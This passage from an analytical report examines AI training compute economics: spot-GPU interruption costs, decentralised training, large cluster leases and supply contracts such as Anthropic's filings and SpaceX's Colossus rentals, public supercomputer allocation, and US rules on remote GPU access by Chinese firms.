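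The rate at which providers take machines back gives a rough estimate of the time lost to interruptions. *AuroraRL* reports a rate of several percent an hour for H100s. It also reports that a spot machine typically lasts only a few hours, which would imply a much higher rate. The next table assumes 3% an hour and that every interruption stops the whole group for ten minutes, including repeated work. The last column divides CoreWeave's $5.01 by the share of time left for training.

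| GPUs that must stop together | Time between interruptions | Share of time left for training | Price of a useful GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (750 nodes) | 2.7 minutes | None | No useful work |
| 752 (94 nodes) | 21 minutes | 53% | $9.45 |
| 72 (9 nodes) | 3.7 hours | 96% | $5.25 |
| 8 (1 node) | 33 hours | 99.5% | $5.04 |

A synchronous run on 6,000 spot GPUs would never make progress. Splitting it into eight decoupled groups would make the run possible, but it would still lose nearly half its time. A machine that only generates attempts for reinforcement learning keeps almost the entire spot discount. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that a replacement machine is always ready. Providers take back spot machines when other customers want them, so replacements are likely to be hard to find.

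### Would these methods widen access?

The case for scattered training is strongest for developers who can find enough GPUs but not all together. A provider with 10,000 GPUs may struggle to free 6,000 at once, but could free blocks of 750 far more easily. By the formula of Wang and colleagues, a queue of 750-GPU jobs is guaranteed to stay stable at loads of up to 92.5%, compared with 40% for 6,000-GPU jobs. With decoupled learners, the blocks needn't all be free on the same day or in the same city. Universities could also combine clusters that are too small to be much use alone. Avraham and colleagues go further and hope that thousands of people with consumer GPUs will jointly train and own frontier models.

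Memory sets a minimum size for each block. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) explains that ordinary training stores 16 bytes per parameter. Its example is Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University and is training a 535-billion-parameter model. That model needs almost 8 tebibytes, while a B200 has 185 gibibytes. Every DiLoCo group holds a complete copy of the model, so each would need at least 44 B200s before it had room for any text. Eight were enough for the 72-billion-parameter Covenant model. Splitting the model between participants, as Agora does, avoids this minimum, but the slow links then have to carry data between layers for every batch.

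A developer also has to pay for the same amount of arithmetic wherever the GPUs are. 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts Marin's run at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, on 11 NVIDIA racks for about three months. The run uses nearly six times as much compute as Covenant-72B and about a hundred times as much as Pluralis-8B. The foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive donated the GPUs, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The racks hold 792 GPUs, so three months comes to about 1.7 million GPU-hours. At 63% efficiency, the same run over the internet would need the equivalent of 2.7 million GPU-hours, so scattered GPUs would have to be at least 37% cheaper per hour to break even.

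Spot machines are often sold at a discount today, partly because so few training runs can use them. If pretraining could run on them, developers would bid for them, and the discount would probably shrink.

Big companies can use the same methods, and they have more chips to use them on. Google developed DiLoCo and its decoupled version, and the team suggests using the decoupled version to combine spare capacity and older chips from distant sites. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join data centres in different regions, because single sites can't supply enough power and cooling. A company with such links can exchange results far more often than volunteers on home connections. Less synchronised training may therefore let a university train a model it couldn't train before, while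 also letting Google train one across several regions.

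## How do companies obtain frontier-scale clusters?

A developer can build its own cluster, sign a supply contract years ahead, or rent a cluster that another company has already built. The largest companies do several of these at once. Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres. According to *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026), it also agreed in 2026 to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 NVIDIA GPUs.

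### The cost of one run and of a year's research

Developers rarely publish what their largest runs cost, so outsiders estimate it from chip counts and public remarks. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. That would take 200,000 H100s about 51 days. The sample run of 6,000 GPUs for three weeks is about 3% as large, even counting each of its newer GPUs as 2.5 H100s.

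*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive runs had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. If that trend continued from Grok 4's cost, a frontier run in mid-2026 would have cost about $1.2 billion.

Developers pay for experiments and abandoned runs as well as for training the models they release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models accounted for less than half of that.

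*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's total bill for compute and infrastructure at $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A $1.2 billion training run would be about 12% of that. The bill includes the GPUs that serve Anthropic's customers, so it overstates what the company spends on research. Still, a developer has to afford more than the final run, because it also needs compute for the research that determines what to train.

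### Companies that build for themselves

Meta built its 83,000-GPU cluster for its own use, and xAI built the two Colossus sites, which now belong to SpaceX. Alderson puts the cost of xAI's data centres at about $40 billion and reports that xAI built the first one in 122 days. Established cloud companies usually take years to complete similar projects.

A company that owns its cluster doesn't have to persuade a provider to keep thousands of GPUs free. But if its models attract fewer users than it expected, it bears the whole loss unless it can rent the unused GPUs to others.

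SpaceX found tenants in Anthropic and Google, which would together pay it $2.17 billion a month at the rates first announced. Alderson estimates that this would recover $40 billion in about 18 months. The estimate leaves out running costs and the lower fees SpaceX charged while it was delivering the GPUs, and it assumes that neither tenant leaves. Even so, renting out a cluster it had built for its own models could repay SpaceX well within the chips' working life.

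### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to buy

OpenAI and Anthropic have relied mainly on supply contracts. In late 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft and, over seven years, $38 billion from Amazon. These totals are commitments to future spending, mostly for capacity the suppliers had not yet built.

Anthropic's terms are easier to examine because the company had to describe them before selling shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October and an amended version a week later. The table combines the terms in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) with the amendment's higher Google figure, reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

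| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After a serious breach that Microsoft fails to remedy; can also cancel capacity never delivered |
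| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

The first three contracts total $276.2 billion, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. It pays only as the suppliers deliver, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The SpaceX figure is a maximum, and Anthropic would pay much less if either side ended the leases early.

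Anthropic is also starting to lease hardware more directly, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Its partners find the land, buildings and power and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the chips. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five-year leases, before interest, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Buildings take years to plan and last for decades, while chips can become outdated in a few years, so Anthropic secures the buildings early and chooses the chips later, when it knows better what it will need.

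As of the November amendment, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases totaled about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $213.8 billion either depends on conditions a partner has yet to meet, such as raising money or securing a building, or falls under contracts with termination rights. The company expected to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. At the third-quarter rate, a year's revenue would be $67.8 billion, so Anthropic needs to keep growing to cover even these payments. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time.

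Companies can avoid such large commitments by buying compute at short notice. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half its compute bill. According to the amendment, this compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. The extra expense was a main cause of a $567 million operating loss, after a $974 million profit the quarter before.

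This is better evidence that flexibility costs extra than most public price lists, because one very large customer is comparing its own contracts for similar compute. But the gap may also reflect timing. If Anthropic signed its long contracts before rents rose in 2026, they would be cheaper even without a discount for length.

### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Google and Amazon also finance Anthropic, which buys compute from them. Under agreements signed in March and April 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and Amazon about $5 billion. Google may provide up to $20 billion more and Amazon up to $15 billion more.

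Some of that money is tied to buying compute. Amazon's $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. Google's money depends on revenue targets and on conditions in certain compute agreements with other companies. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and offers up to $42 billion in financing for the rent.

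These arrangements help a young company sign contracts it couldn't afford with its own cash. They also concentrate risk, because a fall in demand for Anthropic's models would both reduce the value of a supplier's shares in Anthropic and threaten its rental income. The investors have limited control. Zinner reports that Google's new shares carry no votes and that the agreements cap ownership at 14.99% for Google and 12% for Amazon, although each investor can waive its own cap.

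### What went wrong at Colossus 1?

SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on Colossus 1, in Memphis, and two other sites together. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported in June 2026 that the plan ran into technical trouble. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, summarises the causes as ageing network equipment, a mix of chip generations, and delays in communication with the other sites, which were more than 10 miles away.

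Distance alone probably wasn't the main obstacle, since light in a fibre-optic cable covers 10 miles in about 0.08 milliseconds. Even a thousand such trips, one after another, would add less than a tenth of a second to a 20-second training step. Delays from network equipment, or links with too little capacity for the number of GPUs on either side, could hold up a run much longer.

The mixture of chips causes trouble even within one site. TechInformed lists three types at Colossus 1: H100, H200 and the newer GB200. Suppose half the GPUs in a synchronous run are 2.5 times as fast as the rest, and every GPU gets an equal share of each batch. The fast half finishes early and waits, so the whole cluster moves at the speed of the slow half:

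Computing power available, per GPU: (1 + 2.5) ÷ 2 = 1.75

Computing power used, per GPU: 1

Share wasted: 0.75 ÷ 1.75 = 43%

In training, engineers can give the faster GPUs more text, but they also have to work within different memory sizes and divide the model evenly. In inference, a slow GPU delays only the users it serves. The provider can send more requests to the faster chips and keep each copy of the model on one type of chip.

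xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 at Colossus 1, so the site could produce a frontier model by the standards of 2025. Joining it to newer sites for a still larger run was a different task. By May 2026, SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, according to its share-sale filing, as quoted in Willison (2026).

Other writers give a different explanation from Bloomberg's. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*, describes SpaceX as renting out unused capacity, and Alderson suspects that Grok had too few users to fill the data centres. Both explanations could be true, since a site that was awkward for training would be easier to give up if there was little inference to run on it.

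Anthropic's inference demand exceeded its capacity in the American morning, when European and American users were both at work. Pooling couldn't help much because the two groups' demand peaked together, so Anthropic had made use in those hours count more against customers' limits. The company announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that the new GPUs would "directly improve capacity" for Claude subscribers, and it doubled some usage limits the same day. This confirms that it took the site mainly to serve users, though it doesn't rule out some research there.

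### What did Anthropic pay for it?

Many reports gave the rent for Colossus 1 as $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX's final prospectus describes a larger deal, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. The $1.25 billion covered about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus II, not just the 220,000 at Colossus 1. The difference changes the implied price considerably, using 730 hours in a month:

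Colossus 1 alone: $1.25 billion ÷ (220,000 × 730) = $7.78 per GPU-hour

Both sites: $1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 × 730) = $5.27 per GPU-hour

Google's $920 million for 110,000 GPUs comes to $11.46. Alderson guesses that Google got newer chips, which would explain much of the gap.

The original agreements let either side leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term, though most providers want longer ones. SpaceX had built the sites for its own models and kept the right to take them back. It also told the American securities regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed" to other customers if Anthropic left.

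By October the two companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December. The earliest either company could give notice was January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. At the full rate, rent over a 90-day notice period comes to about $9 billion.

Later events tested SpaceX's confidence that it could easily find new tenants. In November, Anthropic executives reportedly told analysts that the arrangement wouldn't continue past the middle of 2027. Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (凤凰网, 2026). Each company had an interest in seeming not to need the other. SpaceX was already discounting the H200s that Anthropic reportedly didn't want to keep.

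Capacity that can be withdrawn on short notice is better suited to inference than to a developer's main training cluster. Anthropic can copy a finished model to other servers and send users there, if it has the servers. Cape Fear Advisors notes that this may be difficult, because SpaceX could give notice in January 2027, while Anthropic expects to pay for nearly all its conditional capacity only after September. The notice period is long enough for a three-week training run but not for a year of research.

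### How did Reflection get a large cluster?

Reflection AI obtained thousands of GB300 GPUs to train Beam, even though it had never before released a model with downloadable parameters. It had raised $2 billion in October 2025 from investors including NVIDIA, which makes the chips and benefits when more companies can afford to rent them.

Reflection also leased GPUs from SpaceX. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reported that the lease covers GB300s at Colossus 2 for $150 million a month, from July 2026 to June 2029. The reported total of $6.3 billion is hard to reconcile with those dates, since 36 payments of $150 million come to $5.4 billion. Beam was also trained on GB300s, but this doesn't prove that it was trained at Colossus 2.

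That rent, $1.8 billion a year, would pay for about 17,900 GPUs at the $11.46 per GPU-hour implied by Google's lease. Beam's pretraining and reinforcement learning took roughly 10.3 million GPU-hours, assuming all the GPUs were in use throughout. That is nearly 80% of what 17,900 GPUs provide in a month, and would cost about $118 million at the same price. Most of the rent would therefore pay for experiments, later models and serving users.

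SpaceX says its cloud contracts typically last three years and let either side leave on 90 days' notice. If Reflection's lease follows this pattern, then after the initial period Reflection is committed to about $450 million in rent at any time, instead of the full three years' $5.4 billion, which a start-up with $2 billion couldn't safely promise. The same clause would let SpaceX take the GPUs back for a tenant that paid more.

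Beam's 10.3 million GPU-hours equal about 26 million H100-hours, if one GB300 does the work of 2.5 H100s. That is roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Reflection AI calls Beam's reasoning "frontier-level" but says the model is competitive overall with GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, and approaches another, Qwen 3.8-Max, on a test with long documents. It also reports that Beam answers a question with a third to a quarter of the computing that many similar models need. These comparisons place Beam among the better models with downloadable parameters but don't show that it matched the best models available only as a service.

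### A large model for $20 million

Arcee AI, a small American company, trained a large model with far less. Its Trinity Large, from January 2026, has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token. Arcee pretrained it on 17 trillion tokens in 33 days, using 2,048 B300 GPUs it got through the compute company Prime Intellect.

The company put the whole effort at $20 million. That covered four models over six months, including salaries, data and storage as well as compute. The final run can account for only part of it:

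2,048 GPUs × 33 days × 24 hours = 1.62 million GPU-hours

At the sample price of $5.00, those hours would cost $8.1 million, or about 40% of the total. At $10.85, the late-November price for a B300, they would cost $17.6 million and leave little for anything else. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore be unable to afford to train the same model in a year when rents double.

The run used less than 2% of the estimated chip time for Grok 4, by the same conversion. Arcee compared the pretrained model with GLM-4.5, a Chinese model from about six months earlier. The first chat version had only light further training and was not a reasoning model, so it was well behind the leading systems on difficult problems. Arcee showed that a small company can rent enough connected GPUs to pretrain a useful large model. Reinforcement learning on the scale of Reflection's would have cost Arcee far more.

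### Do these terms favour rich companies?

A rich developer can commit to longer rentals, keep a cluster busy between training runs and offer better credit. These advantages lower its cost per useful GPU-hour, and it can spend the savings on more GPUs.

In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), US Federal Trade Commission staff also raised concerns about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained shares in the developers or rights to some of their revenue, along with certain rights to be consulted, exercise control or demand exclusivity. The agreements also required the developers to spend much of the money they received on their partner's cloud services.

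The staff warned that partnerships could leave other developers with less access to computing and skilled engineers, make it more expensive for a developer to change clouds, and give the cloud companies technical and commercial information that their rivals don't have.

Anthropic's filing supports part of this argument. In it, Anthropic warns that its cloud suppliers, which also compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things that help them compete. Amazon's promised financing still depends partly on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes. A smaller developer has more reason to worry about this dependence than Anthropic, which has nearly $17 billion in quarterly revenue.

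The same filing shows that a large developer can avoid relying on one cloud. Anthropic buys from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, and its software assigns work to chips from four companies. That software took years of investment to build, though, so switching is easier for Anthropic than for a start-up. OpenAI also loosened its ties to Microsoft, which gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing when OpenAI signed its $250 billion contract in 2025.

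New sellers also give developers more choice. SpaceX became a major provider within months, and Anthropic's suppliers include the neoclouds Lambda and Nscale. But the new capacity has mostly gone to the same customers. Anthropic's rent at full delivery is about 21 times the rent reported for Reflection. Some of the new sellers have also yet to show that they can deliver. Lambda, for example, loses $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment if it fails to secure a building. And SpaceX isn't entirely independent of the incumbents, since Google is a major shareholder.

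Falling costs are a stronger answer to the worry about incumbents. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, and with constant chip prices, matching a model that cost $490 million to train would cost about $61 million two years later.

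Meanwhile the frontier moves on. If its runs cost 2.4 times as much each year, and matching an old model becomes 2.8 times cheaper, then being a year behind cuts the necessary budget by a factor of 2.4 × 2.8, or about 6.8:

budget needed ÷ cost of a current frontier run = 1 ÷ 6.8^(years behind)

| Budget, compared with a current frontier run | Time behind the frontier |
|---|---|
| One half | 4 months |
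| One tenth | 14 months |
| One hundredth | 29 months |

The eight-month estimate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of 5 to 14 months, which would put a developer with a tenth of the budget 11 to 19 months behind. The calculation also assumes that better methods spread quickly to every developer and that older trends still hold now that reinforcement learning uses so much of the compute. If leading companies keep their methods secret, followers will be further behind.

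On these assumptions, expensive clusters delay new entrants but don't shut them out. Being a year behind may not matter much to a company that wants a useful model to adapt for its own customers. But a company that hopes to sell the most capable model on the market might find no buyers if it is a year behind, and would then lack the revenue that pays for the next cluster.

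## What can universities, governments and Chinese companies obtain?

A university with a $15 million grant could pay for the sample run of 6,000 GPUs for three weeks, but it would struggle to get the GPUs. Providers want long commitments, while grants pay out once, and public supercomputers mostly allocate time in small amounts. Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance could afford a frontier cluster, but American export controls keep them from buying the best chips and, since November 2026, have also restricted renting those chips abroad.

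### What a research group can use

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions and found that they typically had one to eight GPUs for days at a time. It also found that, with careful tuning, four A100s could train a one-billion-parameter model in 18 days. The model's original developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, so the tuned run needed less than half as many GPU-days.

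A shared university cluster would take too long to complete the sample run. The 319-GPU cluster described earlier would need 13 months to supply the run's 3,024,000 GPU-hours, even if its chips were as fast as GB300s and nobody else used them.

Renting is also difficult for research groups. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (Sochat and Milroy, 2025), a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, explains that scientific runs are usually short and infrequent, and are funded by one-time grants. A group may need a specialised cluster a few times a month, so a one-year reservation costs too much. On-demand GPUs are often unavailable at the scale a simulation needs.

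The customer usually has to request a quota first, which someone at the provider reviews. Approval doesn't guarantee any machines. When the customer starts a cluster, the provider may supply some of the nodes and keep looking for the rest for up to 35 minutes before the request fails. In one study, the researchers paid $4,000 while waiting for nodes that never came, a cost the provider normally bears under all-or-nothing allocation.

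When Sochat and Milroy compared prices, Amazon charged $31.46 an hour for a server with eight H100s reserved in advance through a Capacity Block, and between $55.04 and $92.46 on demand. Cloud companies also give researchers free credits, but they do so in the hope of gaining a profitable customer, and a group funded by grants may never become one. Few donations are as large as the 792 GPUs given to Marin.

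### How public machines divide their time

Public supercomputers charge researchers little or nothing, so they ration time in other ways. A programme issues a call for proposals, a panel reviews them, and each successful team gets a quota of GPU-hours or node-hours that expires on a set date. The team's jobs then join a shared queue, and the system stops any job that reaches the time limit.

The table compares the main programmes on terms they published by 2025.

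| Programme | Largest machine or award | Allocation rule | Price to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, INCITE | Aurora, about 63,700 GPUs; Frontier, about 37,600 | Yearly competition for large projects | Free if they publish the results |
| Europe, EuroHPC | JUPITER, about 24,000 GPUs | Separate routes for up to 5,000 GPU-hours, up to 50,000, and more | Free, including for start-ups' research |
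| Britain, AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI, 5,448 GPUs | Entry route of up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months; separate calls for more | Free |
| India, IndiaAI Mission | 4,096 GPUs for one company | Government approves projects, private providers supply them | Subsidised, about ₹65 (75 US cents) per GPU-hour on average |

The American government also runs the National AI Research Resource pilot, which matches researchers with computing from public agencies and companies. It suits experiments better than pretraining because the machines belong to many owners.

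A machine's size is a poor guide to how much of it one team can use. EuroHPC's middle route gives up to 50,000 GPU-hours over three months, enough to run 23 GPUs continuously. A run on 6,000 GPUs would use that up in just over eight hours. Britain's entry route gives enough to keep four or five GPUs running.

About 60 of the 50,000-hour grants total as many hours as the sample run, but in practice 60 teams could not pool them to train one model. The operator would have to free 6,000 GPUs on a single machine for the same three weeks. The grants start and expire on different dates, some are for different machines, and each is for a different project. Low-communication training could relax only the need for a single machine.

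Limits on how long a job can run are a problem even for a team with a big enough quota. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives the largest jobs extra priority in the queue and lets them run for 12 hours, while jobs on fewer than 92 nodes get only two hours. Even with the 12-hour limit, a three-week run would have to stop and restart 41 times. If it waited six hours in the queue each time, it would take 31 days instead of 21.

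India instead pays private clouds to supply the GPUs. The programme had about 38,000 by late 2025, spread over many providers, so they don't form one cluster. It still gave one start-up, Sarvam AI, 4,096 H100s for six months (nearly 18 million GPU-hours), with a subsidy of about ₹99 crore ($11 million). In February 2026, Sarvam released models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch.

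Governments can also buy bigger machines. JUPITER, in Germany, cost about €500 million including several years of operation, roughly what Epoch AI estimates xAI spent on training Grok 4. All of JUPITER's GPUs would need to run continuously for about 14 months to supply the H100-hours in that estimate. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced a larger machine for Argonne, with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, to be built with NVIDIA and Oracle. The European Union wants several "gigafactories" of about that size. Unless the allocation rules also change, a bigger machine may lead to more small grants rather than larger ones.

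### Apertus, a large run on a public machine

Switzerland has shown that a public supercomputer can train large language models when its operator sets aside a large part of the machine. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a pair of open language models, in September 2025. The larger model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. They also published the code and the recipe for the data.

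The centre's Alps machine has 10,752 GH200 chips, each of which joins a GPU similar to the H100 to an ordinary processor. The larger model used up to 4,096 of them, or 38% of the machine. According to the project's technical report, each GPU processed 723 tokens a second at that size, so an uninterrupted run would take

15 trillion tokens ÷ (4,096 GPUs × 723 tokens a second) = 59 days

The team estimated that a realistic run would take about 90 days once everything was set up. It expected to lose about a third of that time to restarts and other overheads, more than Reflection lost on Beam. Early in the run, the engineers had trouble with file storage and with a driver feature that moves data between the processor's memory and the GPU's. Throughput rose and became steadier after they fixed these problems.

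Ninety days on 4,096 GPUs is 8.8 million GPU-hours, which would have cost about $24 million at the October 2026 index price for an H100.

The pretrained Apertus model averaged 67.5% on a set of tests of general language understanding. Two models released about a year earlier, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, scored 67.3% and 69.8%. Meta reported 7.0 million H100-hours for its model, and Apertus needs about 5.8 million at full speed. The Swiss team therefore got a similar result to Meta's from a similar amount of computing, while leaving out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training.

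The averages overstate Apertus's overall performance because they leave out mathematics and programming, where the finished chat model was clearly weaker than its commercial rivals. Apertus also lacked the extensive reinforcement learning that trained the leading models of September 2025 to reason through problems. Grok 4 used about 40 times as many GPU-hours as Apertus.

### Many small grants or a few long runs?

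The 8.8 million GPU-hours would have covered 177 grants of 50,000 hours, or about 5,000 runs of the one-billion-parameter model that Khandelwal and colleagues trained on four GPUs. With small grants, many people can test many ideas, more students get trained, and a failed idea uses little compute. Much useful research, such as finding flaws in existing models or adapting them to a new task, doesn't need thousands of GPUs. A panel that picks one team for a huge run may pick the wrong one, or the model may be out of date by the time it is ready.

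But no number of separate small grants will produce a 70-billion-parameter model. Some problems, including hardware failures and unstable training, appear only in large runs, and companies rarely publish full details of theirs. Holders of small grants can also use an open model if its data and code are documented. France chose to support one large run in 2022, when it let an international group train BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on 384 GPUs of a public machine for nearly four months.

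Clearing a machine for a long run wastes little GPU time. By the earlier estimate, each GPU sits idle for about 12 hours while day-long jobs finish, or 0.6% of a 90-day run. The main drawback is that other users have to wait. On Alps, one such run takes about 9% of a year's GPU-hours and more than a third of the machine for three months. On Isambard-AI it would take three-quarters of the machine. One long run a year therefore seems manageable on a machine the size of Alps, but on a smaller one it would push out most other research. Countries with small machines might do better to share a large one.

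### How Chinese companies rented what they couldn't buy

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2023 it extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated this rule in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would therefore also need a licence to buy the chips.

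But it could rent them. A law firm's briefing, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026), traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that supplying computing power through a cloud wasn't subject to its export rules. BIS reaffirmed the position in 2014. A data-centre company in Malaysia could buy the GPUs, keep them in its own building, and let a Chinese customer log in from Shanghai without transferring any chips to the customer.

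The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres. The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell GPUs in Indonesia. A year later, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access.

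### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an "interim final rule", which applies immediately while the government collects comments, due by 19 January 2027. The rule calls the chips "super intelligence" semiconductors because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

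The rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. It covers companies that have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or any country under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS decides applications case by case. Suppliers and data centres have to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

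The licence requirement also applies after chips are sold. A data centre that bought GPUs for other customers needs a licence if it later wants to rent a significant number of them to a Chinese company. A data centre that was already doing so before the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

How much computing is significant? Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", at one data centre or across several linked ones. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. On NVIDIA's published speeds, an H100 scores about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000:

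12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 330 B200s

INF Tech's reported cluster would be about seven times the limit. A Chinese company could stay just under the limit with 760 H100s, which provide 6.7 million GPU-hours a year. That would be enough to train a model like Apertus in about a year, if nothing went wrong. Training Grok 4 on the same GPUs would take 37 years.

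Renting just under the limit at several unconnected data centres would provide more compute. The rule counts data centres together if they form a network that shares resources and balances work as a unified whole, including through digital links. This definition could cover sites that train one model and exchange results only occasionally, but it seems to have been written for sites that one operator runs together. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to consider submitting comments on both the threshold and the method for counting sites together.

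The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. A Chinese social media company can therefore keep a large cluster abroad for recommendations. The exception will be difficult to police, because the same GPUs can train a language model when demand for recommendations is low, and the provider may not see what its customer is running.

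A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. Companies with headquarters or a parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments, so Amazon can expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian neocloud.

The rule also seems to leave Chinese companies free to rent chips that stay in the United States, because its restrictions concern foreign data centres.

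### Renting, buying and importing under different rules

American policy now treats the same chip differently depending on how a Chinese company gets it. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on exports to China of chips such as NVIDIA's H200, but kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China.

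| What a Chinese company wants to do with H200s | American licence policy |
|---|---|
| Import them to China | Case by case, with conditions |
| Buy them for its own data centre abroad | Presumption of denial |
| Rent more than about 760 in a foreign data centre | Case by case |
| Rent fewer | No licence under the new remote-access control |

The B200 doesn't qualify for the January relaxation because its memory is faster than the limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second. Renting abroad was therefore most valuable for the newest chips, and the November rule will probably harm Chinese training most where it depends on those chips.

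How much the rule hurts Chinese companies depends on how many licences BIS grants. If it refuses most of them, companies with big clusters abroad will have to move their training to China, shrink it or split it up. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

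One objection is that the rule appears to retroactively change what was legal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's current position on the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers remotely "contestable". The owners of those data centres could rely on BIS's own published opinions at the time. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang has also objected for years that export controls push Chinese developers towards Chinese chips and so help NVIDIA's competitors.

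SemiAnalysis expects many of the chips that Chinese companies can't rent to be redirected to the United States, Parekh reports. This is easiest for chips that haven't yet shipped. American developers can rent GPUs already running in Malaysia without moving them, but the owners will have to find tenants as large as the Chinese ones. The rule could free about a gigawatt of computing, or some 500,000 GPUs, by the rough estimate quoted earlier.

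### What can Chinese chips replace?

Chinese companies can already train large models on domestic chips. In 2025 Huawei reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. The run reached 30% model FLOPs utilization, compared with 21% for Beam, though high utilization is easier to reach on slower chips.

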